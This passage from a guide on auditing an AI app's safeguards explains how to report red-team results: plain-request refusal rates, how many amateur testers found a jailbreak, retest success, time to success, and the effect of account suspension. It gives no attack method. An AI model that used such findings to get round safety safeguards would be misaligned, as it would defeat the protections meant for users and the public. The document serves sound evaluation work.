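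R depends on the best attack. One amateur's method worked in 70% of new trials, so the auditor estimates R at about 0.30, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.52. Testing the chosen method again on new requests keeps a lucky run from exaggerating its success rate. The row on successes is the easiest to misread, because 51 of the 60 testers failed and a company might want to report that as a robustness of 0.85.

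In this example, the auditor gave the testers only requests that the app had refused when asked plainly, so the testers' successes are unlikely to be requests the safeguards would have let through anyway. To find out how many successes came from persistence alone, the auditor could add a control group that repeats the plain requests for the same number of attempts. The auditor shouldn't subtract 85% from 98% and call the result a resilience gap, because the two rates come from different sets of requests.

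Account suspension needs a separate note because it was off during the test. Suppose the logs show that the company would have suspended five of the nine successful testers before they succeeded. The auditor can report that, but shouldn't lower the count of successes to four, since some of the five might have opened another account.

The effort figure of fifty minutes was the fastest time among 60 people, and a larger group would probably have included someone faster. It also isn't typical of amateurs, since most of the testers still hadn't succeeded after four hours. An auditor who wants to report typical effort has to give testers more time, or state only that more than half needed longer than four hours.

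A two-sentence summary should give one sentence to each question: "The safeguards are running in the app and withheld help on 98% of plain requests. Amateurs given up to four hours found a way around them that worked in 14 of 20 new trials."

Separate fields also limit how much the auditor has to retest. If the company turns on the filter for its business interface in December, the auditor only has to update the entry for that configuration and repeat the plain requests there. If someone publishes a new jailbreak, the auditor only has to attack the app again.
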